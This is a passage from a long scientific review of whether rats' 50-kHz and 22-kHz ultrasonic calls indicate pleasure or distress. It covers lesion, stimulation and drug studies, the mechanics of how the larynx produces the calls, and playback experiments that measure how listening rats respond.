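Burgdorf and colleagues used electric current to destroy tissue on both sides of the VTA in eight rats, and performed the same surgery without current on seven others. All the rats had called often when tickled. A month after surgery, the rats with lesions made fewer FM calls during tickling (t = 2.5, p < 0.05), while their flat calls and 22-kHz calls did not change significantly. They moved about as much as the other rats and did not lose significantly more weight. Dopamine in tissue that included the accumbens was 66% of the comparison group's level, so a partial loss was enough to affect the calls. The researchers also tested the rats one week after surgery but report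 only the one-month result.

Another group of rats received injections of a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. This cut dopamine in the same region to about 9% of normal, and FM calls fell again. However, these rats also moved much less, lost weight, and needed tube feeding. The number of rats is also unclear, because the reported statistics imply 34 and the methods describe no more than 22. The electrical lesions are therefore the better evidence, even though they caused a smaller loss of dopamine.

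Both experiments' results are consistent with the flupenthixol finding that FM calls depend on dopamine more than flat calls do. But the damaged rats may have enjoyed tickling as much as ever and just struggled to make FM calls, which need quicker changes of pitch than flat calls, because losing dopamine impairs many skilled movements. Giving these rats the affective bias test after tickling would help to show whether they enjoyed it less or only had trouble making the calls.

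### The prefrontal cortex and both kinds of call

Researchers have looked for only one kind of call in most of the mapped regions, but the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, can produce both 50-kHz and 22-kHz calls. In their 2020 review, Burgdorf and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating this region evoked 22-kHz calls and damaging it reduced or abolished them. They suggest the outcome of stimulation depends on the exact site and the frequency of the current.

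Burgdorf and Moskal (2023), in *A prefrontal cortex alpha/delta switch controls the transition*, directly tested the effect of stimulation frequency in male rats. They stimulated the medial prefrontal cortex for 30 seconds with groups of pulses arriving either six times or twice a second. Both patterns delivered 30 pulses a second, so the amount of stimulation was the same. The faster rhythm increased 50-kHz calls, and the slower one increased 22-kHz calls.

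The rats' choices changed in the same direction. The researchers put three unfamiliar objects in an arena for five minutes. Touching one object gave the rat a second of the fast rhythm, touching another gave the slow rhythm, and touching the third did nothing. Rats touched the fast-rhythm object more than the inactive one, and the slow-rhythm object less.

This is a better comparison than the one in the 2007 table because it includes stimulation that rats avoid as well as stimulation they seek. Arousal caused by the amount of current cannot explain the difference. A direct effect of current on the vocal system is harder to exclude, because the two stimulation rhythms match the natural pace of the calls. Rats make 50-kHz calls at up to about six a second and 22-kHz calls at about two a second, and their breathing follows similar rhythms. The current might therefore have set the pace of breathing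 and calling, while separately making the object attractive or unpleasant. The researchers also stimulated only rats that reliably called in the pauses between bouts of tickling, so the experiment shows that current can shift the balance of calls, but not that it can start them in a silent rat.

In another test, the researchers repeatedly pinched the rats' necks, which normally produces 22-kHz calls, while a computer monitored the prefrontal cortex for slow rhythms. Fast stimulation delivered as soon as a slow rhythm appeared prevented the 22-kHz calls, but stimulation at random times did not. If other laboratories confirmed this, it would be good evidence that prefrontal activity helps determine the type of call.

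Confirmation matters because the effects are remarkably large and the work comes from the group with a commercial interest in these measures. In the comparison of the two rhythms, the published statistics imply that the effect of frequency on call type accounted for about 95% of the variation not explained by other factors. Such uniform results are surprising because rats differ greatly in how much they call.

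### The touch cortex

Tickling reaches the brain first as touch, so researchers have also looked for the origin of the calls in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In the best-known experiment, published in *Science* in 2016, Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht recorded from neurons in the part of this cortex that represents the rat's trunk. The neurons responded similarly to tickling and play, according to *Why are we ticklish?*, the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin press release that accompanied the paper. Making the rats anxious reduced the neurons' activity and suppressed the calls.

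These recordings suggest that the rat's state has already altered the brain's response to touch at this stage of processing, because a cell that responded only to pressure on the skin should respond in much the same way whether or not the rat is anxious. They don't show that the state is pleasure, since an anxious rat may also hold its body differently or move less under the hand.

Ishiyama and Brecht then stimulated the trunk region with current, and the rats called without being tickled. They concluded that activity there represents the ticklish sensation. This finding complicates the view that the calls are a direct sign of reward, because the touch cortex is not a classic self-stimulation site. The current may have felt like tickling, which the rats enjoyed, or it may have activated a route from the touch cortex to the vocal system whether or not the rats enjoyed it. The first explanation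 predicts that rats would press a lever for this stimulation. If they called but would not press, they would fall into a category for which the 2007 table lists no cases.

Later recordings showed that these neurons also fire when a rat is not being tickled. Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama (2022), in *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex*, recorded from rats that were watching an experimenter tickle another rat. The watching rats called and made small leaps. Neurons in their trunk cortex fired both when the watching rats called and when the tickled rat called. The activity could help to produce the calls, or it could be a response to hearing them.

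### Calling without approaching

If the touch cortex drives the calls, blocking the touch signals it receives should stop the calls. Shimoju (2026) came close to testing this in *Muscimol injection into the ventral posterolateral nucleus of the thalamus*. This nucleus relays touch signals from the body to the cortex, and muscimol is a drug that temporarily inhibits neurons.

In this experiment, ten young adult male rats were stroked instead of tickled. The experimenter held each rat by the skin of its back and stroked its belly for 30 seconds, a little faster than once a second. After a second round of stroking, the experimenter put the rat in a corner of its home cage and timed how long it took to touch the experimenter's hand, up to 30 seconds. Every rat went through this procedure before and after muscimol and, on another day, before and after salt water.

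| Average for ten rats | Before salt water | After salt water | Before muscimol | After muscimol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-kHz calls during 30 seconds of stroking | 75.1 | 87.7 | 69.4 | 90.5 |
| 50-kHz calls in the next 30 seconds | 60.5 | 68.2 | 53.9 | 64.4 |
| Seconds to touch the hand | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 28.0 |

After muscimol, the rats almost stopped approaching the hand but called at least as much as before. Calls also rose after salt water, so the drug probably did not cause the increase. The mix of calls changed only slightly, with somewhat more flat calls after muscimol. Rats given muscimol averaged 56 calls each during the approach test, while the hand was in the cage.

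On the drug, the rats walked and reared about as much as usual, so it had not simply paralysed them. They did explore less, and two had mild trouble placing their front paws. One person did the stroking, recording and analysis, which could have introduced bias, but bias is very unlikely to explain an increase in approach time from one second to 28.

Shimoju proposes that the rats still responded emotionally to stroking but had lost the attention and planning they needed to find and approach the hand. In that case, the calls indicated the rats' state better than their behaviour did. This would also help explain why approach speed was such a weak indicator of preference in Hinchcliffe and colleagues' tickling experiment.

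Another possibility is that the drug removed the rats' desire for more stroking but not their enjoyment of it. The calls would then measure liking, and this would be some of the best evidence that they do. But the results would be the same if stroking had lost its value and the rats kept calling as an automatic response to touch, which would make the calls false positives. Shimoju's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because its only measure of value was approach, which the drug may have made impossible. An affective bias test could distinguish between them if the rats were stroked while on muscimol and made their choice after it wore off.

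The result also limits the role of the touch cortex. Stimulating that cortex can produce calls, but touch can apparently produce them without sending signals through this thalamic relay. The signals do have to travel up the spinal cord, because Shimoju had found in 2025 that damaging the main touch pathway there greatly reduced the calls. From there, they may reach the periaqueductal grey, which gates vocalization, without passing through the thalamus. But Shimoju did not check whether muscimol had blocked touch completely and notes that some signals may still have reached the cortex. The drug may also have spread to neighbouring parts of the thalamus.

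### From reward to feeling

When a rat presses a lever for electrical brain stimulation, this shows that the stimulation is a reward, but not that the rat feels anything. Brain stimulation is central to the disagreement between Panksepp and LeDoux over whether it does.

In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), Panksepp argued that ancient circuits below the cortex generate feelings themselves, in rats as well as in people. Stimulating certain regions there produces whole patterns of emotional behaviour, such as attack, flight or eager exploration, and similar regions produce similar patterns in many mammals. Animals will work to turn the stimulation on in some places and off in others. When surgeons stimulate the corresponding regions in people, patients often report feelings that fit the behaviour. Panksepp thought the match between calls and lever presses was what we would expect if both came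 from the same pleasant state.

LeDoux accepts that the circuits exist and control behaviour, but he argues that these survival circuits, which evolved to deal with threats, food and mates, can work without producing any feeling. In his view, a conscious emotion arises only when further processing, mainly in the cortex, represents what is happening in the rest of the brain and body. People can show bodily reactions to a threatening picture that appears too briefly for them to notice, yet they do not report fear. LeDoux would also explain self-stimulation without feeling, since current can strengthen whatever the animal did just before receiving it, even if the animal does not enjoy it.

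The dispute is hard to settle because animals cannot report what they feel, as experiments on cats in the early twentieth century illustrate. Burgdorf and colleagues write in their review that cats still produced complete, coordinated emotional behaviour after surgeons had removed the cortex. Panksepp's supporters can take this as evidence that emotion begins in the lower brain. LeDoux can reply that it shows how much emotional behaviour a brain can produce without the parts he thinks feelings require.

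People can say what they feel during brain stimulation, so human studies can help interpret the results in rats. In 2015, Choi, Mayberg and colleagues reported on patients who were awake during surgery to implant electrodes for severe depression. During stimulation near the medial prefrontal cortex, one patient smiled, said, "I felt like laughing; I feel good", and mentioned walking the dog. Burgdorf and colleagues compare this with rats, in which stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex produced 50-kHz calls, playful leaps and more social behaviour. Burgdorf and Moskal add scalp recordings from 31 people who imagined joy and sadness. Imagining joy increased the faster "alpha" rhythms and reduced the slow "delta" ones, and imagining sadness did the opposite. They found a similar contrast between rats being tickled and rats being pinched. The match depends partly on how they define alpha.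 In people it is about 10 cycles a second, but they use the word for 6 to 7 cycles a second in rats, which most rodent researchers call theta.

These reports make it more plausible that stimulation feels good to a rat, but they cannot refute LeDoux's objection. The patients had intact human cortices, where he would expect the feeling to arise. They also hoped the treatment would relieve their depression, which may have influenced what they said.

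Human cases also suggest caution in treating lever pressing as a measure of pleasure. In the 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let patients stimulate their own brains by pressing buttons. Some sites gave them pleasure, but the site one patient chose most often, in the thalamus, frustrated him. It made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing to bring it into focus. How often he pressed would have wrongly suggested that he enjoyed this site most.

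## How the brain, breath and larynx produce the calls

Calls, like lever pressing, can mislead as a measure of pleasure because something else may drive them. To produce a call, a rewarded state in the brain has to act through a midbrain gate, the breathing rhythm, several small muscles and a jet of air. A change at any of these stages can alter the calls even if the rat feels the same.

### From the forebrain to the vocal muscles

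The reward regions where stimulation makes rats call lie far from the nerves that control the larynx. *The integrated brain network that controls respiration*, a 2023 review not specific to rats, describes a route between them. The periaqueductal grey (PAG) receives excitatory signals from forebrain regions involved in emotion and inhibitory signals from the cortical areas that plan movement. It then signals to the caudal ventral respiratory group in the hindbrain, the only region that connects directly with all the motor areas needed for vocalizing.

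Much of the detail comes from mice. In 2019, Tschida, Mooney and colleagues identified neurons in the periaqueductal gray that are active when male mice make ultrasonic courtship calls. Activating these neurons made mice call with no female present, and silencing them prevented males from making the calls. In 2020, the same laboratory traced inputs to these neurons from two forebrain regions. Activating the input from the hypothalamus started calls, while activating the input from the amygdala briefly stopped them without disrupting the mouse's other social behaviour.

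The last steps are better established in rats. Neurons in the hindbrain's nucleus ambiguus control the laryngeal muscles through two branches of the vagus nerve, according to *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization*. Cutting the nerves to these muscles stops rodents from making ultrasonic calls. Brudzynski adds that separate hindbrain nuclei set a call's pitch and duration, an arrangement found in animals as different as rats and toadfish.

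Mice have no equivalent of the rat's 22-kHz alarm call, so the mouse work can suggest how a rat's brain switches calling on and off, but not how it selects one type of call over the other.

### The PAG during play and tickling

*Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns* (Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rats need the PAG to call. The researchers injected muscimol, which inhibits neurons, into the PAG of four rats, then tickled them and played a game in which each rat chased the experimenter's hand. Compared with salt water, muscimol reduced calls during tickling of the back (p = 0.027) and the belly (p = 0.003), and the rats joined in the chasing less (p = 0.02). Belly tickling, the stronger stimulus, still produced some calls, perhaps because the drug missed part of the PAG or because signals can reach the larynx by another route.

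The researchers also recorded from 85 PAG neurons in five rats. One group of neurons fired strongly during both tickling and chasing, and most of these were in the lateral columns, which run along the sides of the PAG. This group became active just before and during each call, as we would expect of neurons that help start calls. Most other neurons changed little in activity around the time of a call.

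The team then tickled rats on a brightly lit, raised platform, a setting that makes them anxious. The rats called much less, and the median firing rate of 15 of the strongly responding neurons fell from 11.1 to 9.2 spikes per second. Gloveli and colleagues argue that these neurons do not simply track arousal, since anxiety usually increases arousal.

These neurons may do more than control the voice. When the researchers excluded the moments around each call from the analysis, most of the neurons' firing during tickling hardly changed. Inhibiting the lateral columns with light also reduced calling and social play, though the play result came from only three rats. Those rats played less than comparison rats while the light was on (p = 0.016), but the overall test of whether the light affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.089).

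If the rat's periaqueductal gray (PAG) is needed for both play and calling, inhibiting it should stop both, so the loss of both is not evidence that the calls merely reflect whether a calling circuit is active. But the rat's PAG may also contain neurons that only control calling, as the mouse's does, in which case a rat could enjoy play without calling.

### A whistle in the larynx

Rats make their audible squeals much as people speak, by vibrating their vocal folds, but their ultrasonic calls are whistles. *Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats* recounts early evidence from Laurence Roberts, who had rats breathe light gases in the 1970s. This greatly changed the pitch of their ultrasonic calls but not of their audible ones. Changing the gas alters a whistle's pitch because it depends on how the gas flows and carries sound, while the pitch of a vibrating fold depends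 mainly on the fold.

Researchers have disagreed about what the air strikes to make the whistle. *Laryngeal airway reconstruction indicates that rodent ultrasonic vocalizations are produced by an edge-tone mechanism* (2017) proposed that it strikes a ridge called the alar edge, above a small pouch in the larynx. Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication* (2022) by blowing humidified air through larynges removed from dead rats. With the vocal folds pressed together, all ten larynges whistled, at 25 to 61 kHz. With the folds apart, as the edge explanation requires, only one did. Six of seven larynges still whistled after the team filled the pouch with an aluminium ball, which covered the ridge and stopped air from circulating in the pouch.

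Håkansson and colleagues conclude that air leaves a small gap behind the closed folds as a fast jet and hits the inner wall of the thyroid cartilage, at the front of the larynx. Disturbances travel along the jet to the wall, sound waves travel back, and this feedback settles at a stable pitch:

f = n × u / x

Here f is the frequency, u is the speed of the jet, x is its length and n is a whole number that identifies the whistle's mode, one of several stable pitches. For one larynx, a speed of 33.2 metres per second and a length of 0.71 millimetres give about 47 kHz in the first mode.

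The experiments used only males, and the larynges did not produce the lowest or highest pitches that living rats produce. Which surface the jet hits matters little for inferring affect from the calls, because on either explanation pitch depends on airflow and the shape of the larynx as well as on commands from the brain.

In the team's model of muscle control, which is based partly on muscle actions in humans and dogs, breathing muscles set the pressure and so the speed of the jet. The cricothyroid muscle lengthens the jet, which lowers the pitch, and the thyroarytenoid mostly switches the whistle on and off. Many combinations of muscle activity produce the same pitch, so it is hard to infer the commands to the muscles from the sound. The roles of the muscles are also unsettled, since *Neuroinflammatory Mechanisms and Vocalization Biomarkers in the Pink1−/− Preclinical Model* (2025) attributes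 most of the modulation to the thyroarytenoid.

Tobias Riede recorded laryngeal muscles in living rats and found that during a trill they contract about every 10 milliseconds, in time with the swings in pitch. The sudden pitch jumps in step calls match neither muscle activity nor pressure. Håkansson and colleagues' model reproduces them as jumps between modes, as when a flute changes note because the player blows harder. Researchers who pool trills and step calls as FM calls may therefore be combining a pattern controlled by the muscles with a partly mechanical event.

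### One call per breath

Sirotin, Costa and Laplagne (2014), in *Rodent ultrasonic vocalizations are bound to active sniffing behavior*, measured pressure inside the noses of five male rats while each could hear and smell another rat. The rats made 50-kHz calls only while breathing out, and called frequently only while sniffing quickly, at about 5 to 10 breaths a second. Of nearly 257,000 breaths, 15% contained a call. Rats often sniffed quickly in silence, so sniffing alone does not cause calls.

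Breathing limits how much a rat can call. A call lengthens the exhalation, which typically slows sniffing from about eight breaths a second to six. A contented rat resting at two breaths a second would probably make few 50-kHz calls, and a drug that slows breathing could reduce calls whatever its effect on mood.

Sirotin and colleagues propose counting calls by breath, treating all the ultrasound in one out-breath as a single call. About 58% of the silences they measured were gaps of less than 20 milliseconds within a breath, so counting every fragment separately would more than double the total. Some laboratories have used cut-offs short enough to split calls this way.

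### Whether calls are a by-product of movement

In the late 1970s, Thiessen and colleagues noticed that Mongolian gerbils often call as their forepaws land after a jump. The landing might squeeze air out of the lungs and make a sound by accident. In 1992, Blumberg extended this explanation to rats and other small rodents. His own observations of rats came from high-speed video of one mating pair. Many calls coincided with the female's landings, but he did not report how many.

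In *Rats Synchronize Locomotion with Ultrasonic Vocalizations at the Subsecond Time Scale*, Laplagne and Costa (2016) recorded eight male rats in pairs, with a 25-centimetre gap between the two animals, and tracked their speed on video. Calling rose and fell with speed (r = 0.47 at the best time alignment), so speed could account for roughly a fifth of the moment-to-moment variation in calling.

However, accidental compression of the lungs by footfalls does not explain the calls well. Calling increased about 140 milliseconds before speed did, so faster footfalls could not have caused the increase. Related work from Laplagne's laboratory found calls at every phase of the stride. The rats also called more with another rat nearby than alone at the same speed. Accidental compression also does not explain the precise muscle contractions that produce trills.

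Several experiments show more clearly that calling can change independently of movement. Damage to the ventral tegmental area reduced FM calls while rats moved about as much as before, and morphine made rats move more but call less. In Gloveli and colleagues' experiment, rats called intensely when tickled on their backs but only slightly more than usual when running after a hand. The experimenter's hand could have pressed on the chest during tickling, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the other two.

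These results count against the mechanical explanation, but they do not show that the calls express pleasure. Laplagne and Costa suggest that rats call while moving so that other rats can locate them. A lively rat might then call more than a still one even if it felt no better. *Specific 50-kHz vocalizations are tightly linked to particular types of behavior* (2017) also reports a close link between calls and behaviour in juveniles waiting to play. Neither a squeezed chest nor a single pleasant state readily explains why rats have so many kinds of 50-kHz call.

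### Pitch, modulation and running speed

*The Neurobiology of 50-Khz Vocalizations in Rats*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Panksepp, proposes that a call's pitch reflects locomotor arousal and its frequency modulation reflects valence. Active rats would make high calls and still rats low ones. On this view, a 22-kHz call is low because the rat is inactive, and its pitch alone does not show that the rat feels bad.

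When Laplagne and Costa exposed rats to cat scent, the rats' 22-kHz calls did not increase with their speed. Takahashi and colleagues found that calls near 60 kHz roughly coincided with movement. The low calls that Takahashi's group recorded during fights are harder to interpret, because they may have come from a defeated rat lying still.

The proposal fits calls within the 50-kHz range less well. Laplagne and Costa sorted about 24,000 calls from seven rats. High-pitched trills had no reliable relationship with running speed, whereas step calls, which drop to about 30 to 35 kHz, became roughly ten times as frequent at the highest speeds. Calls that combined flat and trilled parts increased steadily with speed, so modulation is also related to movement. Pure trills are probably the safest FM calls to use as a measure of affect, since they depend least on running and require a dedicated muscle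 pattern.

A better test would vary reward and movement independently. Researchers could train rats to run for sugar after one cue and to hold still for it after another. They could use two more cues to train the rats to run or hold still to avoid a mild shock. Rats should call more whenever they run if the calls depend on movement, but if the calls depend on affect, rats should call more when expecting sugar, even while holding still. Researchers should count the calls before the outcome, because avoiding a shock may itself be pleasant.

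The researchers would also need to record breathing, since a rat expecting sugar may sniff faster. If rats expecting sugar and rats expecting a shock made the same calls when sniffing at the same rate, the calls would add little to a measurement of sniffing. Laplagne and Costa recommend a simpler improvement, which is to track movement on video in every study of calls.

### Sex, age and the shape of the larynx

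The same motor commands can produce different sounds in different rats. In Håkansson and colleagues' model, changing the length of the air jet by 20%, or 0.18 millimetres, can shift the pitch by about 10 kHz. That shift is as large as some reported differences between strains and disease models, so a difference in average pitch between two groups doesn't necessarily mean that their brains or moods differ.

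Males have larger thyroarytenoid muscles than females, and the connections between nerve and muscle also differ. Pregnancy and removal of the ovaries both change the lining of a female's vocal folds. *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences* notes that nobody knows how the differences in nerve and muscle affect the sound.

Hormones can also change how much a rat calls without changing other signs of fear. After a puff of air, castrated males spent less time making 22-kHz calls than intact males or castrated males given testosterone, but they did not freeze or defecate less. Sex differences in calling can also depend on strain. During fear conditioning, Long-Evans females spent more time making 22-kHz calls than Long-Evans males, while Sprague-Dawley females spent less time than Sprague-Dawley males.

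Age has similar effects. Isolation calls lengthen as pups mature, though the situation that prompts the calls stays the same. A growing larynx should also lower the whistle's pitch if the speed of the air jet does not change. Comparing each rat with itself avoids most of these problems over a few days, but not across puberty or pregnancy.

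## Playback: what the calls do to rats that hear them

Rats respond to each other's calls, even though the caller's larynx, sex and age all affect how the calls sound. In a playback experiment, a loudspeaker replaces the calling rat, so the experimenter knows exactly what the listener heard and can compare real calls with artificial sounds of the same length and pitch.

The listener's response is only indirect evidence about the caller, because the two animals may be in different states. A mother rat approaches a pup that is making isolation calls, but that doesn't mean the pup is content. *Playback of Alarm and Appetitive Calls Differentially Impacts Vocal, Heart-Rate, and Motor* (Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which 50-kHz playback reduced fighting, but a rat might make a call that calms its opponent because the caller is afraid.

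Researchers could learn more about callers from playback if the calls caused emotional contagion, in which one animal takes on another's affective state. To demonstrate contagion, they would have to show that the listener's state changes and that it comes to match the caller's.

### Approaching the calls and working to hear them

In the 2007 experiments in *Ultrasonic Communication in Rats*, Markus Wöhr and Rainer Schwarting put one rat at a time in the centre of a raised eight-arm maze, with a loudspeaker beyond the end of one arm. After 15 minutes of silence, they played three one-minute recordings with ten-minute breaks between them.

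In the first experiment, 12 juvenile males moved more during 50-kHz calls than during background noise. They also spent more time in the three arms nearest the speaker than in the three farthest from it, although they had preferred the far arms before any sounds began. During 22-kHz calls, the rats moved less than during 50-kHz calls, but not significantly less than during background noise (p = 0.73).

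The next two experiments tested 19 juvenile and 36 adult males with artificial tones as well as real 50-kHz calls. Each tone matched the length and main pitch of a real call but did not vary in pitch or loudness. The juveniles approached both kinds of sound, but only the real calls made them move around more. The adults responded about equally to both. Rats therefore approach 50-kHz sounds even without frequency modulation, the feature most closely tied to reward in the rats that make the calls.

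Burgdorf and colleagues obtained a different result in 2008, when they made rats work to hear the calls. According to Wöhr and Schwarting, the rats worked for FM calls but not for flat ones. This is better evidence than approach that FM calls are rewarding to hear, because a rat might approach a sound just to investigate it. But FM and flat calls also differ in their main pitch, and Wöhr and Schwarting's tones had the pitch of FM calls, so pitch may have mattered more than modulation in both studies.

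Even if FM calls are rewarding to hear, the caller may not have been enjoying itself. Wöhr and Schwarting recorded the 50-kHz calls they played from a male exploring a cage that smelled of a cage mate. He had no partner to play with and may have been looking for his companion. Listeners might have approached because they could use the calls to locate another rat.

The recording is a 3.5-second sequence of 13 calls from a single rat, played over and over, and several later experiments used the same sequence. Testing more rats with it makes us more certain of how rats respond to these 13 calls, but doesn't show whether they respond the same way to calls from other rats or other situations.

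### Dopamine and heart rate in listeners

In 2014, Willuhn and colleagues reported that 50-kHz playback triggers a rapid release of dopamine in a listener's nucleus accumbens. According to Olszyński and colleagues, rats that released more dopamine also approached more. This supports the view that the calls engage the listener's reward system. But dopamine release is not a clear sign of pleasure, because a rat that hears a possible companion and wants to find it could show the same response without coming to share the caller's good mood.

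Olszyński and colleagues measured heart rate in about 60 adult rats, half of them housed alone and half in pairs. Each rat heard ten seconds of natural 50-kHz calls, natural 22-kHz calls and artificial versions of both, with five minutes of silence after each sound. Heart rate rose after the 50-kHz sounds and fell sharply during and after the 22-kHz sounds. The difference lasted almost three minutes.

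These opposite responses show that rats distinguish the two kinds of sound, but they are weak evidence that one feels good and the other bad. The rats ran around more during the 50-kHz sounds, which raises heart rate. Heart rate also rises when a rat is reunited with a cage mate that has been stressed, so a rise is not specific to positive states. The fall after 22-kHz sounds is harder to explain by movement, because heart rate dropped before the rats slowed down. The fall could be part of a defensive response, or the rats may have been attending to an unexpected sound. The 50-kHz sounds also caused a brief drop before the rise.

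The artificial tones had almost the same effects as the real calls, although the real 22-kHz calls reduced heart rate and movement somewhat more. Most of the response therefore seems to depend on pitch and timing, which the tones shared with the calls.

### Rats that call back

Rats often answer playback with calls of their own, but studies differ on which calls they make. It is therefore unclear whether these responses reliably show how the listener felt about what it heard.

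Olszyński and colleagues counted an average of 60 to 78 50-kHz response calls, depending on housing, in the two minutes after natural 50-kHz playback began. After natural 22-kHz playback, the average was about 20 calls, also nearly all 50-kHz. Only three rats answered this playback with long 22-kHz calls, making five in total. The 50-kHz responses to alarm calls suggest that 50-kHz calls don't always express a positive state. The rats may instead have been trying to contact the unseen caller.

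Berz, Wöhr and Schwarting found a very different pattern in *Response Calls Evoked by Playback of Natural 50-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Rats*. They played the 13-call sequence to 108 juvenile male Wistar and Sprague-Dawley rats. Many called back, but they rarely responded to noise with the same timing and loudness. Most of the response calls were below 32 kHz, the usual dividing line between 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls.

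| Group | Rats that called | Share of all calls below 32 kHz | Average share for each calling rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wistar | 33 of 42 | 88% | 69% |
| Sprague-Dawley | 12 of 18 | 74% | 44% |
| Wistar, given salt water | 15 of 24 | 93% | 73% |
| Wistar, given haloperidol | 20 of 24 | 98% | 83% |

The two columns of percentages differ because some rats called far more than others. Among Sprague-Dawley rats, low calls made up 74% of the total, but the average rat made more high calls than low ones. Reporting only the total would give the most vocal rats too much weight.

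Haloperidol, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors, did not significantly change the number of response calls, whereas flupenthixol reduced FM calls in tickled rats. This difference may be because so few of the response calls were in the 50-kHz range. Berz and colleagues consider several explanations for the low-frequency calls. The listener may be frustrated because it can't reach the caller, or it may be trying to make contact or appease the other rat. It may also be in a mixed state, since the same rats approached the speaker and often started with higher calls before switching to lower ones.

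*Ultrasonic vocalizations near 30 kHz may indicate excitement rather than distress* (Lupfer, Brandenburger and Machado, 2023) is based on work with female Wistar rats. If this interpretation is right, a cut-off at 32 kHz would count some excited calls as distress. The same cut-off could also count some aversive calls as positive, since *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning* describes aversive calls well above 32 kHz. Researchers therefore need another measure of a listener's state before they can use its response calls to decide whether it feels good.

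### Startle during playback

One such measure is the startle reflex, a sudden muscle contraction after a loud noise. Rats startle more strongly when they hear or see a cue that predicts something unpleasant, and less strongly when the cue predicts something pleasant. Researchers established this link between startle and affect without relying on calls.

In *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, Bartsoen, Vloeberghs and colleagues (2026) measured startle in rats listening to calls. Their first experiment used 12 males and 12 females, tested at about four weeks of age and again at about 11 weeks. On the first day, each rat got used to a small tube with a movement sensor underneath. On each of the next three days, it spent five minutes in the tube before hearing one of three recordings: 50-kHz calls with background noise, 22-kHz calls with background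 noise, or background noise alone. The order varied between rats.

Playback continued for about 20 minutes while the rat heard 70 bursts of noise at unpredictable intervals, ten at each of seven levels from 78 to 120 decibels. The researchers analysed the three loudest levels, from 106 decibels up, because quieter bursts did not reliably startle the rats.

Juvenile and adult rats of both sexes startled less during 50-kHz calls than during either of the other recordings. The 22-kHz calls did not increase startle in any group.

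Bartsoen and colleagues suspected that the background noise had made the 22-kHz calls less convincing, because it came from a rat walking around its cage and rats usually freeze while making alarm calls. For the second experiment, they removed the noise from the 22-kHz recording and added a silent condition. They tested 32 new rats, 16 of each sex, again as juveniles and as adults. The 50-kHz calls again reduced startle in all four groups, and the 22-kHz calls still did not increase it.

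The reduction did not differ significantly between the sexes or ages. Rats with a large reduction as juveniles also tended to have one as adults (r = 0.38). The calculation counted each of the 56 rats as three separate data points, one for each noise level, so the correlation is less certain than its published p-value suggests. The main result is much more secure because it appeared in two separate sets of rats and in both sexes.

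### What else could reduce startle

Anxiety-reducing drugs also weaken startle, so the calls may have made the rats less anxious without giving them any pleasure. Bartsoen and colleagues consider this explanation but favour the view that the calls induced a positive state, partly because of how the rats called back. The juveniles in the first experiment made 1,247 calls, 97% of them typical 50-kHz calls. They called most during 50-kHz playback, when their own calls also varied more in pitch.

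This argument's premise is that 50-kHz calls express positive affect, so its conclusion can't also be evidence for what the calls mean. Both teams played the same sequence of 50-kHz calls, so it is also puzzling that Berz and colleagues found low-pitched response calls instead. Confinement in a tube may have changed how the rats responded. Scorers in both studies also had to separate the rats' own calls from the recorded ones, which is hardest when both are near 50 kHz.

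Bartsoen and colleagues also report that startle fell more in the 18 rats that made more than four calls during 50-kHz playback than in the six that made fewer. But they analysed the two groups separately and did not test whether the size of the effect differed between them. The high-calling group had three times as many rats, so it would tend to give stronger statistical results even if the effect were the same size in both groups.

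The timing of the sounds may explain the results without involving pleasure or anxiety. A weak sound reduces the startle response to a loud one that follows within a few tens to a few hundreds of milliseconds, an effect called prepulse inhibition. The 50-kHz recording contained about 4,420 calls in 20 minutes, or one every 0.27 seconds on average, so most noise bursts would have come soon after the start of a call. The 22-kHz recording contained only about 580 calls, or one every two seconds, and far fewer bursts would have followed the start of a call that closely. Prepulse inhibition could therefore reduce startle during 50-kHz calls and have much less effect during 22-kHz calls, as the results show.

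Prepulse inhibition does not readily explain why the reduction became smaller over the session, but the rats may have paid less attention to the recording as it repeated. The experiments had no control sound with the rhythm of the 50-kHz calls. The noise that Berz and colleagues used would be a good control, because it matches the timing and loudness of the calls but rarely makes rats call back. If this noise reduced startle as much as the calls did, the calls' effect on startle would not be evidence of shared affect.

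### Judging ambiguous cues after playback

Judgement bias tests are another way to check whether playback changes a listener's state, and they avoid the timing problem because the rat can make its choices after the calls have stopped. Saito and colleagues reported in 2016 that rats became more optimistic after hearing 50-kHz calls and more pessimistic after hearing 22-kHz calls, compared with rats that heard no calls.

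In *Balancing consistency and flexibility* (July 2026), Bierbaum and colleagues tried to produce the same shifts using recordings from Saito's team. They trained 22 female rats in a maze with three arms. One outer arm led to a piece of sweet cereal and the other to a piece soaked in bitter quinine. They then opened the middle arm, timed how long each rat took to reach the bowl at the end, and counted a fast approach as optimistic. They compared this time with the rat's times in the two outer arms, so that a rat would not count as pessimistic just because it ran slowly.

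After two rounds of testing without playback, half the rats heard 50-kHz calls for ten minutes before each session of a third round, and the other half heard 22-kHz calls. The two groups did not differ significantly in how optimistic they were. They also behaved similarly in three standard anxiety tests, with the calls playing throughout.

This is only weak evidence that playback has no effect. A simple comparison of two groups of 11 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations. The experiment also lacked a group that heard no calls, so it could have missed a shift in judgement that both recordings caused in the same direction. Bierbaum and colleagues add that their rats were females of a different strain from Saito's males and heard the calls for half as long each time. The rats may also have got used to the recordings,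 because rats approach 50-kHz playback less with repetition.

Still, the result makes it harder to treat contagion as established. If hearing a few minutes of calls reliably put rats in a good or bad mood, the effect should also appear in rats of the other sex and a different strain. So far, only one of the two judgement bias experiments has found an effect.

### Learning to fear 22-kHz calls

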